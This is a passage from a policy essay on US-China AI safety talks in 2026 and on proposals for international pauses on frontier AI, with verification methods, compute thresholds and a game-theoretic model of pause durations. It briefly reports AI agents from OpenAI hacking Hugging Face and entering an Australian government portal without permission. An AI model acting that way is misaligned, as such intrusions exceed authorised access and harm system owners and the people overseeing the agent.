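The arrangement also covers only two countries. Australia isn't one of them, and in June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission.

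Governments also have to answer when the other side calls. In February 2023, China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The agreement suggests that both governments know the existing arrangements aren't good enough.

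People have compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which began as a teletype link in 1963. In 1971 the two governments added a duty to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. American and Chinese negotiators could add a similar duty to the AI channel by defining an AI incident and setting a deadline for reporting it. This duty would bind governments, not labs directly.

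### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could be the start of a shared method, although it would be much less than an agreement on a test that both would use. The two countries also could not safely share everything, because a detailed test for biological weapons knowledge might itself contain dangerous information, and a lab that had seen the questions could train its model to pass.

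Six days later the Commerce Department published its new rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Earlier that day, Trump had told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that they had to manage carefully. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

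At their meeting, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks from AI and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Negotiators were supposed to work out the details of the incident channel that day, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention the channel or the exchange of testing practices. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account says Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism.

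The Americans claimed more after they returned home. On 20 November, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent told CNBC the same day that both leaders wanted a human involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't be able to take major military action on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would cover far more than the nuclear statement of 2024. Both governments had put the nuclear statement in writing, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the broader agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026),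 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

Even a written version would need definitions. An officer given ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by a machine takes part in the decision, but may have no real control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments set clear limits. The understanding also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would do nothing about competition between labs to build more capable models.

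Judged by the same standard as the earlier talks, the Shenzhen talks produced another statement, and its most specific part is publicly known only through Bessent. The "joint guardrails" could become a duty or a shared method if the two governments write them down.

### The G20 in Miami

Trump and Xi's next chance to do that is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at the Trump family's Doral resort, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump told Fox News Xi would come. But on 4 December Trump told reporters that China would be represented and didn't say by whom, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026).

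A common safety rule is very unlikely to come out of the G20 itself. As host, the United States has cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and wants to discuss deregulation, energy and technological innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reported.

A private meeting between Trump and Xi offers a better chance of progress. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported as early as July that American officials saw the summit largely as a backdrop for such a meeting. Even there, AI will have to compete with tariffs for time, because the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January and they did not settle its future in Shenzhen.

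### Why there is no common rule

The American government gives two main reasons for refusing binding international rules: that they would stifle a valuable technology, and that the United States is safer if it stays ahead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks.

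A US lead may well help with Chinese models, but it wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Bessent's reasoning also makes agreement harder, because the United States is asking China to cooperate on safety while openly trying to keep it behind in AI.

China says it wants common rules. In July, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, along with laws, monitoring and early warning systems. In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for the UN to have a central role, which he said would make governance fairer. China objects to American restrictions on its industry and to agreements that a few Western countries write without it. At the Washington summit, Xi asked the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to The Korea Times' paraphrase of the Chinese account.

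It's hard to know how far China would go. Beijing risks very little by calling for global rules while Washington is certain to reject them. China's offer would be more convincing if China first required its own labs to limit catastrophic risks. China also has an obvious reason to prefer the UN as a forum, since the United States is often outnumbered there.

Distrust affects even proposals that neither government made. In September Trump called warnings about AI a conspiracy that would help China. Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering that would help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. Each side has some reason for suspicion, because Amodei wants the two countries to cooperate on limits but also wants to stop China from becoming the dominant power in AI.

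Agreements also differ in how much a government loses if the other side cheats. The United States loses nothing if China ignores a statement it signed or doesn't answer the incident channel. But if American labs slow down and Chinese labs secretly don't, the United States could lose months of its lead before it finds out. So governments can agree on statements and channels without much trust, but they would want good evidence of compliance before accepting a limit on their labs.

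Trump's talk of joint guardrails may be more consistent with his objections to "globalist" regulation than it sounds, since a deal between two governments needn't involve the UN or any other international body. China still wants the UN to have the central role, but Guo called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance, so Beijing doesn't seem to think it has to choose between them. An agreement between the two countries would cover nearly every lab close to the frontier.

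## The case for an agreement between states, and how it could be checked

Under a national rule, each American lab would know that its domestic rivals had the same duties. But the American government would then be in the position the labs are in now, afraid to slow down because a rival country might not. People who want an agreement between states therefore say a national rule only moves the race from companies to countries.

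How much this matters depends on how long the safety work takes. If labs need an extra month to test each model, the United States can fit that within its lead of about half a year. If they need several years, no lead that anyone has measured is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects labs to need many years and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't say so outright. Nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe, so this disagreement can't be settled yet.

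### Floors, pacing and a halt

An agreement could take one of three forms:

- Under a shared safety floor, each government would hold its own labs to the same minimum.
- Under agreed pacing, governments would also limit how fast their labs advance.
- Under a halt, governments would stop development beyond a certain point until they agreed it was safe to go on. A ban is a halt with no planned end.

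A country that cheated on a safety floor by skipping a month of tests would gain about a month, but one that secretly kept working through a two-year halt could gain far more. Rivals would therefore want much better evidence that a country was complying with a halt. A halt is easier to check in one respect, though, because any large training run would break it, whereas inspectors enforcing a safety floor would have to judge whether a lab had tested its model well enough.

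### What the advocates ask for

The mildest request came from employees of the leading labs, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. thezvi, who reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says 1,224 people signed. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society may need the option to buy time. They asked the American government to support work with other countries on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier".

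The signatories wanted the tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. One count that thezvi cites put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Signing committed nobody to anything, and the letter names no particular tool or treaty. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger.

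MIRI is an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Its researchers want a halt that could last decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these limits on training:

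- Nobody may train a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP.
- Anyone who uses between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Smaller training runs need no approval.

MIRI's upper limit on training computation would be a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. DeepSeek's R1, from early 2025, took about four times MIRI's limit. People could keep using existing models and still develop specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars.

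Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but point out that the computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, so limits on computation alone would have to keep tightening until they covered ordinary computers.

They want the whole world to join eventually. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, and that somebody else would catch up after perhaps a couple of years of a pause by both countries. They accept that their plan would mean giving up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, and that governments currently lack the will to adopt it. They therefore suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

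A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development in the US until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office. The bill would also make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence worldwide, but the domestic pause wouldn't depend on China's agreement. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

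The ban has some popular support. According to AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In December a group called Irreplaceable started a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s to halt all frontier development, AP reported.

The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cause trouble in a treaty. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that today's best models already qualify. Two governments that distrust each other would need a limit they could measure, which is why MIRI's draft bases its limit on computation.

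### What inspectors would have to find

To check a limit on training, each government would need to know how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are being used for. The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. At typical efficiency, an Nvidia H100 does about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second.

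| H100 chips | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 160 | 6 months | 50 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a cheat could buy 160 for around $5 million, put them in one room and exceed the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit in six months. An agreement that restricted only runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP would be much easier to check, because a cheat would need thousands of chips and many megawatts of electricity.

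As the bottom row of the table shows, a legitimate data centre with 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in three days if it stopped serving its customers. An inspector who visited once a month would probably miss it. MIRI's plan therefore gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first.

### Ways of checking

No single method would be enough, but several together might be.

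| Method | What a government could learn | What it could miss | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The chips and training runs the other side admits to | Anything the other side hides | Some domestic reporting laws, but no exchange between the United States and China |
| Chip inventories | Who bought chips and where they should be | Smuggled chips and older stock | Sellers' records and American export licences, but no shared register |
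| Satellite images and power data | Where the large data centres are | Small sites, and what the chips are doing | Governments and private researchers can both use these |
| Inspections | How many chips a site has and, with constant access, how it uses them | Sites the inspectors don't know about | Evaluators inside some labs, by invitation, but no inspections between the two governments |
| Mechanisms in the chips | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Chips without the mechanism, and owners who tamper with it | Early research |
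| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened | Some national protections, but no joint programme |

New chips are the easiest to track because only a few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues don't think governments can rely on owners to report them voluntarily. China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. The researchers would combine sales records with compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections at short notice.

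Mechanisms built into chips could reduce the need for inspectors. A chip might keep a record of its work that its owner can't alter. Governments might also limit how fast chips can exchange data, because training a large model requires many chips to exchange a lot of data, while answering users' questions usually requires much less. But an owner could refuse to install the software these mechanisms need, and Scher and colleagues say inspectors would still need to know where the chips were.

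*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the fullest technical survey, describes further difficulties. Developers can spread training over several sites, officials would have trouble defining an "AI chip", and it may be very hard to build checks that a highly capable AI system couldn't defeat. The survey lists mechanisms that engineers must start developing early for governments to have them in time. The need to start early is a good argument for the employees' letter, even if nobody wants to slow down yet.

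Pacing also requires someone to measure how fast AI is progressing. METR has begun to do this at Anthropic, where it found that models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. This suggests that outsiders can estimate the pace if a lab gives them access. Labs would probably be less willing to give that access to evaluators working for a rival government.

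Checking a shared minimum safety standard would require different evidence. Inspectors would have to see the safety tests themselves or trust the other country's regulator to enforce them. The 2025 survey gives only an initial sketch of how governments could verify that every frontier project had made a proper case for its safety.

### How long a pause could last

Even a well-monitored pause may become harder to keep over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, which helps it less as the gap closes. Let $G$ be the gap, $a$ the speed of the follower's own research, and $\delta$ the share of the gap that copying closes each month. When these speeds are constant, the follower catches up after

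$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

If the follower initially gains about four times as much from copying as from its own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead. Gan therefore concludes that the follower would overtake the leader after 12 months.

If both countries agree to pause for 36 months, the gap between their models stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more chips to use. It would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. This leaves the leader less and less time to discover the cheating and restart its own research.

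Gan then asks when both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his example, a pause that both keep is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2, but if its rival finds out in time, they are back in a race. Let $m$ be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal the cheating, and $w$ the number of months available to catch it. A country does at least as well by complying when

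$$2.5 \ge 3.2e^{-mw} + (1-e^{-mw}), \quad \text{which means} \quad mw \ge 0.383$$

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$. A country will join only if $2.5 - 27m$ is at least 1, so it will accept an $m$ of up to about 0.056. The agreement therefore works only while there are at least 6.9 months to catch a cheat, and after 18.9 months there are fewer.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
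|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

With cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned pause. After month 31.8, a cheater would not have time to overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule. Safety research helps because it makes keeping the agreement more valuable. Limiting the growth in computing power would also help, because that growth shortens the time available.

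These dates are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the result changes a lot with how dangerous a race is. Under his main scenario's own risks, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the agreement can't start until month 6.1 and fails after month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that a country would rather let a cheat win than restart its own research, so its threat to restart isn't credible. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement lasts about three days at the original monitoring cost.

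The model also counts the follower as the winner if it overtakes the paused leader, but in the example's figures the leader would still finish first if it restarted on schedule. The clock therefore matters mainly if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for an attack. On the other hand, Gan assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, which makes the agreement look easier to keep than it would be.

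The result is still a useful warning to anyone planning a long pause. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, has a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China pause for five years. They would probably have to make monitoring cheaper or restrict new chips to keep the pause going that long.

### Cheating and secrets

The usual objection is that China would sign and then cheat, and Chinese officials could say the same about the United States. Advocates reply that inspectors don't have to catch every violation. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching cheating in time is enough to deter it.

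That may not reassure a government, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if each country paid for all the monitoring it thought worthwhile, a country that cheated at the start of the pause would still have about a 51% chance of success. A president who feared losing a war would want much better odds. The reply works better for a safety floor, because a country would gain less from undetected cheating.

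Punishing violations is also difficult. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and would allow countries to go as far as disrupting a forbidden project. The United States and China could put great pressure on a smaller country, but neither could easily force the other to stop. Between the two, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed its own work.

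Advocates can also argue that a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips. MIRI's researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, so intelligence agencies could watch for experts who disappeared from public life. They think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, which is a reason to start monitoring early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but they answer that a race to superintelligence could give a handful of people far more power than any inspectorate would have.

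Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than cheating. Inspectors with constant access to a data centre might learn how a lab trains its models, who its customers are or what it does for the armed forces. They might also see weaknesses that their own government could use in a cyberattack. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, cited by Gan, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country.

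Gan's model leaves out the danger of losing secrets, because his monitoring cost counts only resources. Doubling that cost in the model prevents the agreement from starting, so the loss of secrets could easily prevent it too. Engineers could reduce the problem with devices that report how much computation a site has done and nothing about the AI model. Both governments would need to trust the devices, so they would probably have to design and test them together.

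### Whether a national rule has to come first

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American labs would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. But the talks could take too long. The Basel agreement on bank capital took 18 months from the American and British proposal, longer than either MIRI or Gan estimates the United States could pause alone.

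A milder national rule would use up the lead more slowly, but it wouldn't delay AI progress much. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei proposes would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He calls both figures very uncertain.

Some national rules could make the world less safe if the follower kept racing. Gan tests a rule that makes the leader's researchers use a model from some months earlier, which resembles Amodei's wait. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world rises from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down late, when models are most dangerous, and the follower can catch up. Making the leader use 25% of its computing power for safety lowers the chance to 57%. Both results assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. Without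 that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is at least 97% with either rule or with none, so neither rule does much good without an agreement.

This is a reason to start with national safety floors and leave the strictest speed limits until other countries agree to match them. Reporting duties are especially urgent, because the American government can't declare its labs' training runs to China, or promise to limit them, until it knows what those labs are doing. A law requiring the labs to report wouldn't give up any of America's lead, and it would be useful even if the talks failed. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, wants to start with stronger domestic transparency about training and internal use, together with work on verifiable international coordination.
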